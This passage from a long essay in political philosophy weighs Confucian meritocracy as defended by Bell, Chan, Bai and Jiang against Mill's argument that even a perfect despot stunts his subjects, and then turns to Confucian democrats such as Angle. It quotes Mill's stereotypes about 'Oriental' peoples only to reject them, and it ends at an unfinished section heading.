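Bell wants consent because it would quiet people who question the system and let its leaders relax their controls. He does not say that giving it makes people's lives better. But he expects that many people would not accept even a well-run meritocracy unless they had more say in it. If he is right, they want something from political participation besides good policy, although it doesn't follow that a life without it is worse.

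### Abuse of power and frozen hierarchies

To prevent abuse of power, Bell proposes independent supervisory institutions, higher salaries for officials and better moral education. He also supports the rule of law. The weak point of his proposal is the appointment of supervisors. If the top leaders appoint them, the supervisors depend on the people they are supposed to restrain.

In Bell and Zhang (2025), *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?*, Zhang Qianfan, a legal scholar at Peking University, argues that electoral democracy is the best system overall both for getting good government and for preventing abuses of power, and so rejects the contrast between democracy and meritocracy. Bell replies that Zhang compares the worst of Chinese reality with the best possible results of elections. Bell thinks we should compare the ideal of political meritocracy with the ideal of democracy,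 or China's imperfect system with the systems of large countries at a similar level of development.

That is a reasonable rule, but comparing ideals cannot settle this dispute. In an ideal meritocracy no leader abuses power, so nobody needs a way to remove one, but elections are useful against abuse because real leaders are not ideal. Bell has a better argument when he compares real countries. He says that India and Indonesia hold elections and are even more corrupt than China, and that voters may only feel that they can remove corrupt leaders. However, he also calls corruption a deadly threat to the Chinese system, because without elections as a safety valve people blame the system as a whole.

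Bell also assumes that officials selected on merit will care more than elected politicians about the long-term good of everyone. The review of *Beyond Liberal Democracy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions this. It argues that independent judges would protect minorities more reliably than a chamber of scholars, because judges would see enforcing minority rights as their duty, while the scholars, as legislators, would treat those rights as open to debate.

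A frozen hierarchy is one in which the same kind of people keep passing power to each other. Bell gives Singapore and France as examples of countries whose political elites have become arrogant and lost sympathy with ordinary people. He recommends that leaders speak more humbly about themselves, send promising young officials to poor regions for a few years, and reduce economic inequality. He would also let the idea of merit change so that people with different talents could rise. These measures might help, but the people already at the top would have to carry them out, which would mean helping others compete with their own children. Elections do not solve this problem either, since rich and well-connected families also win them.

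### Bell's ideal and China's actual system

By 2026 Bell thought the gap between his ideal and Chinese practice was growing. From 2017 he served as a dean at Shandong University, where he admired his colleagues' hard work but had to help carry out policies he considered plainly mistaken. In early 2022 the university had to enforce lockdowns against the Omicron variant of the coronavirus long after it was clear to him that they would fail. Bell now says he is more pessimistic because there is "more centralization and rigid adherence to higher level dictates". He adds that his exchange with his critics could not be published in mainland China.

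Bell gives several reasons for the growing repression in China. American efforts to hold back China's development have strengthened the security forces. The anti-corruption campaign has purged millions of officials and given the leadership many enemies. Marxist ideology has also returned. Bell also reports a simpler explanation from the philosopher Xinzhong Yao, who argues that political meritocracy has no mechanism to stop one charismatic leader from becoming a tyrant. Bell disputes this because China still has collective leadership in principle, but he admits that he doesn't know how it works, or whether the top leader has surrounded himself with yes-men.

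In 2017 a party official told Bell that the department responsible for promotions chooses its own staff partly for their ability to keep secrets, and Bell accepted that some secrecy is an unavoidable drawback of selecting the best candidates. But if outsiders can't see why one official rises and another doesn't, they can't tell whether the system rewards merit or loyalty, which is a problem for Bell's theory.

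Bell still opposes elections for the top leaders. He points out that China has not gone to war since 1979 and that 800 million people have escaped poverty, which he credits at least partly to talented and hard-working officials. Li (2026) observes in *China's Anti-corruption Calls for Reform* that Bell places his hopes in future generations of leaders. Bell's evidence is that almost every Chinese person under fifty he has met favours a more open government. Even if younger people do favour it, the system would have to promote those who hold that view, and Bell's own account suggests that it currently rewards obedience to higher levels. Criticism is also the main way his model lets ordinary citizens take part in national politics, so censorship removes much of the role it leaves them.

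### Chan on authority as service

Chan begins *Confucian Perfectionism* with the purpose of authority. Perfectionism here is the view that political institutions should help people live good lives. The kings of the ancient Zhou dynasty claimed to rule by Heaven's Mandate. On Chan's reading, the mandate gave the ruler a right to govern on condition that he protected and promoted the people's well-being. It did not make him the owner of the land and people, or make the people the owners of political power.

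Mencius said that the people are of supreme importance and the ruler comes last. Xunzi said that Heaven established the lord for the sake of the people. Chan combines these ideas into the service conception of authority, a name he borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In this conception, the ruler has power over the people, but the office has value only because it benefits them. The person who holds the office still has worth of his own, as everyone does.

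On this view, nobody has a natural right to political power. Chan compares a ruler's rights with those of the police, who have special powers because using them properly protects other people. He extends the argument to voters. A citizen who votes exercises some power over everyone else, so the right to vote must also be justified by the people's good.

Chan holds that a ruler needs sufficient virtue and ability, so the service conception does not require an endless search for the best possible one. Only vices serious enough to do the people significant harm justify removing him, on Chan's view. Constant changes of leadership would make government less effective. A mediocre magistrate who keeps the granaries full can therefore stay in office even if an abler candidate is available.

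So far this is compatible with a good king whom nobody elected. Chan adds a second condition, that the governed accept the ruler freely and not from fear or habit. In a passage quoted in *Democracy without Autonomy* (Chiu, 2017), Chan writes that true authority requires both a ruler's ability to look after his people and "the willing acceptance of his rule by the people". A ruler has to win people's hearts to gain this acceptance, because he cannot get it from force or from his office alone.

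Chan also says that the early Confucians saw this relationship as valuable and satisfying in itself. His account of the good life includes virtuous social relationships. If a good relationship between a people and its government is one of these, then people who merely fear their competent ruler lack part of a good life, even if their families are happy. Chan does not draw this conclusion in the passages Chiu quotes, but it follows from the two claims together.

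### Chan's case for elections

David Wong, a philosopher at Duke University, identifies the behaviour of actual rulers as a central problem for Chan's ideal, in which the ruler governs in a caring and trustworthy way and the people willingly support him. Chan responds by supporting competitive elections. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defends them on both instrumental and expressive grounds. Elections help to ensure that government serves the people, because voters can remove leaders who fail them. They also let people show that they willingly accept their rulers. A ruler can't tell whether the crowds in the street support him if people can't safely stay at home.

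Because this argument does not rest on a principle of equal political power, Chan can propose a second legislative chamber that voters do not elect. The chamber is meant to give talented and virtuous people more influence and to educate the public by their example. The reviewer compares it with the original United States Senate, whose members were chosen by state legislatures.

Under this plan, citizens keep every kind of participation except choosing the members of the second chamber. They can hold office, vote for the government, and advise and criticise those in power. Chan also supports free speech and other civil and political rights, but he regards human rights as a fallback for when virtuous relationships have broken down, which people in an ideal Confucian society would not need. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, on this view, human rights are not rights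 people have simply because they are human.

Chan argues that civic education will work better if it teaches people to live well than if it teaches them only to be good citizens, because more people care about being a good person than about being a good citizen. The honesty and concern for others that people learn in their families would then also help them vote responsibly.

### Whether Chan relies on more autonomy than he admits

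Chan distinguishes two kinds of autonomy, or self-government. Moral autonomy concerns a person's relation to morality, and personal autonomy concerns how she directs her life. He accepts that people should endorse morality voluntarily and reflect on it, but denies that they create the moral law for themselves. He treats personal autonomy as one value among several, which well-being and ethical ideals can sometimes outweigh. Traditional Confucianism had no ideal of personal autonomy, but Chan thinks it matters more now because people in modern societies move around, meet different ways of life and have to make more choices.

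Yvonne Chiu argues that Chan's own political model depends on more autonomy than this. Suppose voters freely choose a policy that will harm only themselves. A government that cares only about their good would have a reason to overrule them, but democrats let the decision stand. Chiu considers several reasons Chan might give for respecting it. Voters may learn from their mistakes, though this isn't guaranteed. A good public debate may develop patience and humility, but it can still end in a bad decision. Respecting the vote may keep democracy stable, and democracy protects people from oppression. If these reasons don't fully explain the willingness to respect a harmful choice, she thinks the rest reveals a belief that choosing has some value in itself.

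The stability argument is stronger than she allows. A government that could overrule votes it judged harmful could easily abuse that power, so Chan has a reason to respect bad decisions without claiming that making them is good for anyone.

Chiu's other main argument is about how people come to hold Confucian values. Chan does not want the modern state to promote Confucianism as a complete doctrine, because citizens disagree about how to live. He would let it promote particular goods such as family life and the arts. People who become committed Confucians in such a society must therefore sincerely choose Confucianism from many alternatives. Chiu concludes that choosing for oneself is both necessary and intrinsically valuable in Chan's model.

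She shows that it is necessary, but not that it is valuable in itself or part of a good life. Even so, the argument makes willing acceptance a more demanding condition than it first appears. Chan says that Confucian moral reflection does not necessarily require a free society in which all ideas compete equally. But if people have never heard the case against their ruler, or would lose their jobs for repeating it, we can't easily tell whether they accept the ruler willingly or out of habit or fear. Chan's position therefore requires that people have considerable freedom to criticise and refuse, whether or not he values autonomy for its own sake.

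### Bai on limiting democracy to protect liberty

In *Against Political Equality*, Bai (2020) argues that in the time of Confucius and Mencius, the old Chinese order of small communities under noble families was giving way to large states full of strangers, much as happened in early modern Europe. Noble birth could no longer settle who should rule. The early Confucians more or less accepted equality, upward mobility and the accountability of rulers, but had reservations about self-government. Bai summarises their position as government for the people and of the people, but not by the people.

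Bai's reason recalls Mencius's division between those who work with their minds and those who work with their strength. People who work long hours have little chance to study public affairs, so Bai doubts that they can make sound political decisions. This goes further than saying they have no time to hold office. The argument is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A farmer may know little about designing a flood barrier, but he knows whether his fields flooded last spring, and that may be enough to judge the people who built it.

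Bai thinks that reforms within ordinary democracy cannot solve the problem. He proposes a regime that combines democratic and meritocratic elements. It would have elections at the local level and considerable self-government at the middle levels. At the top, an elected house could share power with a house whose members qualify by examination or experience. He wants an inequality of power that benefits the worst-off the most, which resembles the American philosopher John Rawls's condition for fair inequalities of income.

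Citizens would keep a national vote in Bai's system, which Bell would not give them, but their elected representatives could not govern alone. Citizens would also remain eligible for office and free to criticise the government, because Bai wants to keep individual rights and the rule of law. In his 2026 article *Democracy and liberalism are incompatible*, Bai argues that the rise of populist parties is a success of democracy, since they gain power by winning votes. He thinks liberalism, not democracy, is in decline, and he intends his proposal to protect it by limiting democracy and equality.

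Bai is right that majority rule differs from individual liberty, and that a majority can attack liberty. But an unelected house can attack it too, or protect it only for people like its own members. His proposal needs courts and rights strong enough to restrain both houses, and if a country has those, they may already do much of what he wants from the meritocrats.

The philosopher Steven Wall accepts Bai's rejection of equal political power for the sake of argument. He suggests that Bai's view is compatible with basic moral equality, the idea that everyone's life matters equally, but not with the ideal of social equality. A government could give a citizen excellent health care and weigh her interests as heavily as anyone else's, and she could still feel that it treated her as an inferior by discounting her opinion. *Defending Political Equality* (2019), a Confucian reply to Bai, argues that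 his criticism is powerful against one conception of democracy, but that democrats who adopt other conceptions have strong answers. It concludes that Confucianism favours democratic institutions over Bai's hybrid.

### Jiang Qing's three houses

The Confucian scholar Jiang Qing makes a more radical proposal in *A Confucian Constitutional Order* (2013). His legislature would have three houses, each with its own source of legitimacy. Confucian scholars would sit in one, representing the sacred authority of Heaven. A descendant of Confucius would lead another, which would represent China's history and culture. Citizens would elect only the House of the People, through popular votes and occupational groups. A bill would need the support of at least two houses, and the scholars could veto any bill. Ordinary people would have a national vote, but the two unelected houses could pass laws without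 the consent of the people's representatives. The house representing history and culture departs from political meritocracy by giving weight to ancestry.

### Whether an unelected chamber can last

Bell's objection to mixed systems applies to Chan, Bai and Jiang. He predicts that once people elect part of a national legislature by one person, one vote, they will see that part as the legitimate one, and it will push the other aside. Some historical evidence supports this. Britain's House of Lords lost its power to block most legislation in 1911, and Americans have elected their senators directly since 1913. But the original method of choosing senators lasted more than a century, so a mixed system can survive a long time even if voters eventually change it.

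Bai replies that Bell's own system faces the same danger, because voters could reject it at the next referendum. If Bell thinks education can persuade people to keep supporting rulers they did not elect, he should accept that it could also persuade them to support a mixed legislature.

Bell also believes that meritocracy requires one-party rule, because officials will not spend decades in training unless they expect it to lead to high office. Bai answers that they will still train if they have worthwhile work to do while their party is out of power. An able politician who loses office in the United States can teach at a university or run a company and return to government later. If Bai is right, a country can train experienced leaders and still let its citizens remove them from office.

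## Mill's argument that a good despot stunts the people he governs

Bell, Chan and Bai disagree about how to find able rulers and how to restrain them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill set both problems aside by imagining an absolute ruler who governs with perfect competence and goodwill. He argued that even this ruler would harm his people, because without a voice in public affairs they would lose intellectual, practical and moral capacities. If Mill is right, his argument counts against even a flawless meritocracy, to the extent that the system leaves people without a voice.

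### The all-seeing despot

Mill rejected the claim, common in his time, that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He thought it rested on a serious mistake about what good government is. To show why, he assumed a despot under whom the laws are good, the best people fill every post, the courts are just, and taxes are as light and fair as circumstances allow.

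Mill pointed out that supposing a good despot assumes a great deal. The despot would have to be "all-seeing", knowing in detail how every branch of government was working in every district, with only the same twenty-four hours a day as the humblest labourer. Failing that, he would have to find a great many honest and able officials to work under supervision, and a few outstanding ones he could trust to supervise the rest. Mill could hardly imagine such a person taking the job except to rescue a country from something intolerable. But Mill said that his argument did not depend on this difficulty. Even if the despot managed it all, one man of "superhuman mental activity" would be running the affairs of "a mentally passive people".

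By imagining a good despot who sees everything, Mill sets aside another of his arguments for popular government for the sake of the example. Later in the chapter, he says that people's interests are safe only when the people themselves can defend them, because even well-meaning rulers overlook those who have no voice. He thought British members of Parliament sincerely wanted to do right by the working classes, but that hardly any of them ever looked at a strike as the strikers did. An all-seeing despot would know how the strikers saw it, so Mill objects instead to the despot's effect on the people he governs.

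### The argument in steps

Mill did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The despot governs as well as anyone could.
2. His absolute power leaves everyone else without a voice in their collective affairs.
3. Nearly everyone needs the prospect of some practical result before making the effort to think hard.
4. Under the despot, therefore, most people stop thinking seriously about public affairs, and their intelligence shrinks to fit their private business.
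5. Feelings depend on action, so people care about the things they do something for.
6. Under the despot, therefore, people have nothing to do for their country and stop caring about it, and their sympathies narrow.
7. The most important task of a government is to improve the intelligence, virtue and energy of its people.
8. The good despot therefore fails at the most important task of government.

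Mill accepts that some thinking will continue under a good despot. Families will still need some practical sense to run their own lives, a few scholars will study for pleasure, and officials will learn the routines of administration. Everyone else will know public affairs only as someone who has never used a tool knows carpentry. The despot may let them make suggestions, but only people with an established reputation could expect their suggestions to reach him.

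Mill writes that "the food of feeling is action," and that even affection within a family depends on what its members freely do for one another. A man who has mended his neighbour's roof will probably care more about the neighbour than a man who has only greeted him. Mill applies the same reasoning to the nation. He thinks people who can do nothing for their country won't care about it, and he repeats an old saying that a despotism has at most one patriot, the despot himself. He doesn't expect religion to make up for the loss, because under a despotism it shrinks to a concern with one's own salvation.

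The premise about the main task of government comes from the previous chapter, where Mill says that we should judge a government by what it makes of its citizens as well as by how it manages their affairs. He puts the citizens first for two reasons. First, good government depends on good people, since fair court procedures are useless if witnesses lie and judges take bribes. Second, the whole purpose of government is the people's well-being, and Mill treats a developed mind and character as a large part of well-being. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he says that the highest praise for any state of affairs is that it brings people nearer to the best they can be.

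The practical reason is much weaker once Mill grants that the despot governs perfectly, since the courts then already work well. It is stronger if a worse ruler may come next. Mill believed that the mild rule of the emperor Augustus had so weakened the Romans that they lacked the spirit to rebel against his harsh successor, Tiberius. He therefore thought that a good despot does more harm than a bad one in a civilised country. But if every later ruler were as good as the first, the argument would have to rest on the other reason, that people whose minds and sympathies stay small live worse lives, even if nothing bad ever happens to them.

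### A despot who educates his people, or leaves them free

A good despot could educate his people instead of keeping them passive, and Mill agrees that really educating them would be the best excuse for despotism. But he argues that people who learn to think for themselves eventually want to control their own actions. Even the education that the Jesuits, a Catholic teaching order, gave the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century left them with a taste for freedom. The despot must therefore choose between schooling that leaves people little better than machines and schooling that leads them to demand a share in his power.

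One group of philosophers is weak evidence for such a general law. Still, Bell concedes something similar about modern societies: he says economic development has led people to demand democracy. Even if Mill's prediction is right, it shows only that educated people will want to govern themselves. Someone could accept that and still think these people would live just as well without governing themselves.

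The despot could also allow an open press, let towns run their own affairs, and consult an elected council, while keeping the power to tax and make laws. Mill says this would remove many of the evils of despotism, because people could develop a capacity for public affairs. But sooner or later the majority will oppose something the despot wants. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king whom nobody can remove. If he refuses, he has to silence his critics or live with a lasting conflict, which Mill expected him to lose.

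However much liberty the people enjoy, they hold it "on sufferance", meaning the ruler may take it back whenever he likes. Mill calls them "legally slaves", though of a prudent or indulgent master.

This argument does not depend on what happens to anyone's mind. Suppose a newspaper editor under such a despot prints whatever she likes for forty years without interference. She may be as sharp and public-spirited as any editor in a free country, but she has needed his permission every day and has never had a way to hold him to it. Mill adds that people in her position could never forget their dependence. That is doubtful, since people often forget risks that never come to anything, but her dependence is a matter of law and would remain even if she forgot it.

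Bell's model is open to this objection because, unlike Chan's, it gives citizens no national vote with which to regain permission to criticise their leaders if the leaders withdraw it.

### Active and passive characters

Later in the chapter, Mill contrasts active people, who struggle against evils and try to change their circumstances, with passive people, who endure evils and adapt to them. Most of us prefer passive neighbours, because a contented man is not a dangerous rival, but Mill holds that discontented people bring about every improvement in human affairs.

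Mill admits that the passive type might seem morally better, since contentment is supposed to be a virtue, but he answers that much apparent contentment is really frustrated desire. People who want what others have but make no effort to get it tend to resent those who have it, while people who are busy improving their own lives usually wish others well. Mill does admire contented people who are indifferent to wealth and keep striving for "spiritual worth" or for the good of others, a description that fits Confucius's poor disciple Yan Hui rather well.

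Mill thinks that government by one person or a few favours passive people. Rulers who answer to nobody need quiet subjects, and people stop trying when they know they can't succeed, even if their rulers don't punish them for trying. A good despot may be worse in this respect than a bad one, because a bad despot who has satisfied his own pleasures may leave people alone, whereas a good one insists on improving how they do their own work. Mill's example is Colbert, the minister of Louis XIV, whose regulations tied the main French manufactures to fixed processes. A weaver who isn't allowed to change how she weaves has little reason to think about weaving. But a despot as competent as the one Mill imagined would presumably notice this and leave her alone, so the example supports his argument better for real reforming ministers than for a perfect ruler.

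### How much participation Mill asks for

Mill does not ask that everyone hold high office. He settles on representative government as the ideal because, in any community larger than a small town, most people can take part in only minor public business. He and the Confucian meritocrats agree on the modest claim that a good life does not require a career in government.

Mill says that in the best form of government, every citizen has a voice in the ultimate control of the state and must also, at least occasionally, carry out some public function. His examples are English juries and parish offices and, on a larger scale, the popular courts and assembly of ancient Athens. A juror holds authority over a collective decision for a few days, so Mill wants everyone to have a small and temporary share in ruling. Advice and criticism are not enough for him, because people without votes can only plead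 "from outside the door". Eligibility also matters to Mill, who says that freedom has its full effect on character only in people who are full citizens or expect to become so.

A shopkeeper on a jury has to weigh the interests of people he has never met, follow a rule even when he would prefer a different outcome, and discuss the case with other jurors, some of whom know more than he does. Mill thought that most men's work never demanded this of them. Without it, he says, a man sees his neighbour only as a rival, and even private morality suffers. Mill's claim is hard to believe of any village where people help each other bring in the harvest.

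Mill argues that having a vote educates people because it gives others a reason to persuade them. He compares those without votes to the audience in a courtroom. The lawyers address the jurors, and the audience's opinion doesn't affect the verdict, so the audience has little reason to form one. As evidence, he says that an average middle-class woman knows and cares much less about politics than her husband or brothers. This is a better comparison than most of his, because a woman and her brothers grew up in the same house on the same income. But she had usually had less schooling and fewer opportunities outside the home, so the lack of a vote may explain only part of the difference.

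Mill did not apply his argument consistently. He would have denied the vote to anyone who could not copy an English sentence and do a simple sum in front of the registrar, anyone who paid no taxes, and anyone who had received poor relief in roughly the previous five years. Yet by his account these were often the people with the most to gain from political life, because they had the fewest other reasons to think beyond their daily work. He hoped the exclusions would be temporary, and wanted everyone to have access to schooling and to pay some tax, but he insisted that universal teaching come before universal voting.

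### Extra votes for the educated

Mill believed that everyone should have a voice, but not an equal one. He proposed giving two or more votes to people in occupations he thought required more intelligence, such as foremen, merchants and bankers, once they had done the work successfully for about three years. Members of the professions and university graduates would also qualify. He opposed giving extra votes for wealth itself, except as a stopgap, and wanted voluntary examinations so that even the poorest person could prove he deserved extra votes. He considered equal voting wrong in principle because citizens would learn from it that ignorance deserved as much power as knowledge.

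This puts Mill fairly close to Chan and Bai, who also keep elections while giving more weight to the able. His open examination resembles the Chinese ideal, though it awards votes rather than office.

However, Mill thought the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else, because they would then pass laws in their own interest. He also thought that power without opposition is bad for the minds of those who hold it, because they no longer need to give reasons and they lose patience with anyone who tells them they are wrong. He wanted each class to have enough power to prevail when reason was on its side, but not otherwise.

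Mill had already turned this into an objection to recruiting all the ablest people into government. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook), he considers a proposal to select all English civil servants by competitive examination. Opponents said the posts would not attract the highest talent. Mill replied that this was a safeguard. If the government employed everyone of great ability, nobody outside it would be competent to criticise it, and the officials themselves would sink into routine. He says a Chinese mandarin is as much the creature of a despotism as the humblest farmer. So a meritocracy could stunt its rulers as well as its subjects, unless many able people stayed outside it and remained free to criticise.

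*The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill intended the extra votes to be permanent, though many interpreters see them as a temporary step towards universal suffrage. Turner notes in *What justifies electoral voice?* (2024) that Mill conceded in his *Autobiography* that the extra votes might not be necessary in a country where everyone had an adequate education.

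Turner mainly addresses a different puzzle, which is why an incompetent person should have even one vote if votes should follow competence. Mill could answer that voting would improve her mind, but he also says that denying her the vote is a "personal injustice" regardless of the educational benefits. Turner's solution is that a vote has two functions. It lets a person influence policy, which takes competence, and it lets her inform the legislature of her interests and perspective, which she knows better than anyone. Influence should vary with competence, but everyone needs a vote to make her interests and perspective known.

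Turner's reading makes good sense of Mill's views on ordinary parliaments, but it gives Mill less to say against the all-seeing despot, who would already know what everyone's interests were. Mill also writes that people are degraded, "whether aware of it or not", when others take unlimited power over their destiny without consulting them, and this objection would apply however much the despot knew. But then it is hard to see why extra votes for the educated don't also degrade everyone else a little. In a passage that Turner quotes, the philosopher David Brink asks why anyone should mind being "branded a nobody" and not mind at all being "branded a lesser somebody".

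### Whether people think only when it has an effect

Mill's argument about intelligence depends on the claim that few people think hard without the prospect of a practical result. He treats this as obvious and offers no evidence. Plenty of people think hard about chess problems or local history with no practical result in view. Mill could reply that they rarely study tax policy that way, which is probably true.

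A more serious difficulty is that Mill's premise, that people think only when their thinking will have an effect, also counts against voting. One vote in an electorate of millions almost never changes the result, so by this premise a voter has little more reason to study politics than a despot's subject has. This is easy to miss in the comparison with a courtroom, since a juror is one of twelve. Mill can still say that politicians must address voters, and that people who hear arguments and discuss them with friends become better informed. But that argument relies on conversation and on voters being worth persuading, and does not need his premise about practical results. The premise is much more plausible for juries, parish offices and town councils, where a person can see what his effort has changed. Bell's model, which includes elected village leaders, could offer some opportunities of this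 kind.

Mill also names other ways to get the training. In *On Liberty*, he recommends voluntary associations that run businesses and charities, alongside juries and local government, because they accustom people to managing joint concerns. A temple committee that rebuilds a bridge has to raise money, settle quarrels over the route, and consider travellers who will never thank it. The good despot's subjects get no such practice because Mill defines him as managing all their collective interests for them. A despot who left the bridge to the committee would do much less damage to its members' minds, though the committee would exist only as long as he allowed it.

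### China and the "Oriental" state

Mill appeals to history to support his argument. He says that a people under a good despot will decline, or will stay in "the condition of an Oriental people" if it has never risen above it. He claims that Greece and Rome fell back into that condition within a few generations of losing their freedom. Elsewhere in the chapter, he calls "Orientals" the most envious people on earth, citing their tales and their belief in the evil eye. His remarks about "Orientals" are stereotypes about hundreds of millions of people with very different histories, and they prove nothing about the effects of despotism.

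Mill's remarks on China in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being* bear directly on political meritocracy. He calls China "a warning example". He praises it for its early sages, for teaching their wisdom to everyone, and for giving "the posts of honour and power" to those who had learned the most. Yet he says the Chinese had stood still for thousands of years, when one would expect such a people to lead the world, and that only foreigners could improve them further.

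Mill was wrong that China had stood still, since the imperial examinations he was describing changed a great deal between the Sui and Song dynasties. His explanation for the supposed standstill also has little to do with votes. He blames custom and uniform education for making everyone alike, and warns that public opinion was doing the same to England, which had an elected parliament. If he was right about England, people with a voice in government can become stunted too. He even says in the same chapter that despotism does not do its worst as long as individuality survives under it.

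Mill also uses better-known cases, contrasting the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, and Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria and pre-revolutionary France. He finds the free states richer and better governed. But these countries differed in trade, religion and geography as well as in freedom. Mill is also comparing how well the governments performed, and he had already granted that a good despot would govern well. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about whether people under an excellent ruler would lose their abilities.

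### Despotism for peoples Mill judged unready

Mill accepted despotism for some peoples. *On Liberty* restricts its principle of liberty to adults in civilised societies, and Mill says there that despotism over "barbarians" is legitimate if it aims at their improvement and achieves it. In *Considerations*, he ranks peoples by how much control they need. He says that those who have never learned to obey need a nearly absolute ruler, and that those used to slavery need "leading-strings", the straps parents used to teach toddlers to walk. He thought the Incas of Peru and the Jesuits of Paraguay had governed in this second way. He also says that rule by more civilised foreigners often greatly benefits a people.

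These passages offered a justification for colonial rule, and they also complicate the stunting thesis. If despotism can improve some people, lacking a voice does not always stunt them. Mill then has to say when despotism stops improving people and starts stunting them, and his answer relies on a scale of civilisation that he never carefully defines. A defender of one-party rule could use the same exception to argue that the people are not yet ready for a voice in government. Mill also says that extremely passive people are unfit for representative government because they would elect their own tyrants. Since he believes that despotism makes people passive, a despot could cite the passivity he had caused as his reason for staying in power.

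Mill attached a condition to the exception that is worth keeping, which is that leading-strings are acceptable only as a way of teaching people to walk alone. Likewise, he accepts a temporary dictator in an emergency only if the dictator uses all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom, as Solon did in Athens. A ruler who claims that his people are not ready to govern themselves should therefore hand over more of his work to them over time.

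### What is left of the thesis

Without the stereotypes, the ranking of peoples and the sweeping claim about motivation, Mill's argument leaves a smaller thesis. People who never take part in public decisions have little practice in weighing strangers' interests against their own, and little reason to learn how public matters work. They are likely to be worse at both than they could have been. This does not imply national decline or envy. It allows that people may be clever and kind at home and at work, and that a charity or a trade association could supply some of the missing practice. Only evidence about actual people can settle how large the loss is, and Mill had very little of it.

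Lacking an ability does not always make a life worse. Most people in cities cannot plough a field, and their lives are no worse for it. Mill's argument works only if a person who lacks judgement about common affairs and concern for strangers is missing part of a good life. Confucians treat humaneness as the central virtue, so they can hardly disagree about concern for strangers, but they can deny that people must take part in politics to develop it.

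The argument from sufferance does not depend on Mill's claim that despotism stunts people. It would apply even if a despot's subjects were as thoughtful and generous as any free people, because they would still have no way to stop him if he changed his mind.

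## Confucian critics who hold that virtue needs political participation

Mill thought that people with no public role would develop narrower sympathies. A Confucian meritocrat can reply that people learn concern for others at home, but some Confucians think this is not enough. Confucian democrats hold that Confucian values call for democratic participation, and some of them argue that people excluded from public life cannot become as good as they otherwise could. They disagree with Bell, Chan and Bai about what Confucianism requires, so the dispute is not between Eastern and Western thought.

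Stephen Angle, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, argues most directly that virtue requires political participation. He sets out his position, which he calls progressive Confucianism, in *Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy* (2012). Billioud (2014), reviewing the book, explains that "progressive" has two senses. Angle is committed to the moral progress of individuals and societies, and he shares other progressive movements' criticism of social, economic and political oppression.

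### Mou Zongsan and the sage who obeys the law

Angle builds on the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), who wanted to keep the Confucian link between morality and politics but thought that earlier thinkers had made it too direct. If good government simply means rule by good people, a ruler who claims to be good can treat any limit on his power as an obstacle to virtue. Mou feared that morality would absorb politics and lead to the excesses of the Chinese emperors or of a totalitarian state.

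Mou's remedy was an idea he called self-restriction. In his theory of knowledge, the moral mind has to hold back so that the knowing mind can work. A doctor who cares about a patient still has to put her feelings aside while she reads his scan, and she does so because she wants him to get well. Mou thought virtue must restrict itself in politics too, so someone who truly wants the people's good will accept laws and institutions whose authority does not depend on his own goodness. In Angle's version, "even sages cannot violate the constitution".

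Suppose a wise governor is certain that a valley needs a dam before the rains come, but the law requires him to hold a hearing for the families who would lose their land. On Mou's view, he should hold the hearing, because he may have overlooked something and because a later governor with no wisdom will claim to be just as certain. Mou rejected the view that the governor's wisdom is a reason to skip it.

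Mou and Angle hold that Confucianism is compatible with democracy and also gives Confucians reasons to want it, because virtue cannot be fulfilled in politics without democratic institutions. Their argument for self-restriction, that even virtuous rulers must accept legal limits, does not establish this on its own, because a constitution enforced by independent judges can bind an unelected ruler. It does help answer Mill's complaint that a despot's subjects have their freedoms only as long as the despot allows them. If the law requires a governor to give families a hearing, they do not depend on his good character. But Angle needs a further argument that ordinary people should take part in government as well as be protected from it.

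### Why Angle thinks everyone needs a public role

That argument starts from *li*, a central term of the neo-Confucians, who revived and systematised Confucian thought from the Song dynasty onward. Angle translates it as "coherence", meaning the way things in the world can fit together into a single, changing harmony. *Li* is valuable, and because Confucians identified it with Heaven, it is also a source of authority. Anyone can in principle understand it, so no sage or bureaucracy has sole access to it.

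Angle gives two reasons for preferring democracy to an enlightened despot or an elite bureaucracy. Democratic institutions offer the best chance of reaching coherent decisions, and they allow individuals to develop morally as far as they can. Mill's all-seeing despot would make the first reason idle, since he already decides perfectly. The second would still apply. Put as premises and a conclusion, it looks like this:

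1. Confucians want everyone to be able to grow morally, whether or not they hold office.
2. Moral growth includes learning to see how the needs of many people fit together, and acting on what one sees.
3. Helping to shape public goals is very important for this kind of growth.
4. People with no chance to do so are therefore likely to grow less than they could have.
5. A Confucian society should therefore give everyone a public role.

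The first premise has good classical support, since Mencius thought that a peasant could become a sage. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Angle develops through the treatment of women. He argues that a society that confines women to the private sphere limits the kind of virtue they can aspire to. He connects this with moral luck, the way circumstances outside people's control affect how good they can become. Confucians who care about virtue must therefore criticise social arrangements as well as individual conduct.

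A woman in Song China might have managed a household of thirty people, keeping the accounts, settling quarrels and nursing the old. She might have had more patience and judgement than the local magistrate, but she would never have had to ask whether a tax that spared her district was fair to the next one. If there is a virtue of justice among strangers, she would have had little chance to practise it.

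Angle's argument could make participation part of virtue or only a help to it. He writes that opportunities to shape public goals are "of great importance to one's moral development", which describes a help, and something else might help as much. His remark about women suggests that participation is part of virtue itself. Some virtues consist partly in doing something, as nobody can be a good host without guests. If public justice is such a virtue, taking part in public decisions is part of having it. But it is still only one virtue, and few would say that people live worse lives because they never get the chance to show courage in battle. Angle could answer that justice among strangers is harder to do without, because it extends humaneness, which Confucians already place at the centre of a good life.

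Angle's argument supports a modest level of participation. Unlike Chan, who thinks nobody owns political power, Angle places authority in the people, but he says his argument does not require every adult to have an equal say. He does not reject all hierarchy, since on his account oppression occurs between groups, while deference belongs mainly to relations between individuals. In *Confucian Leadership Meets Confucian Democracy* (2022), he adds that the key traditional insights about leadership still matter in a constitutional democracy. By his argument, a law that bars women from office is wrong, but Mill's extra votes and Chan's second chamber are not clearly wrong, provided that everyone keeps some real part in shaping public goals.

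### Kim's case for an equal right to take part

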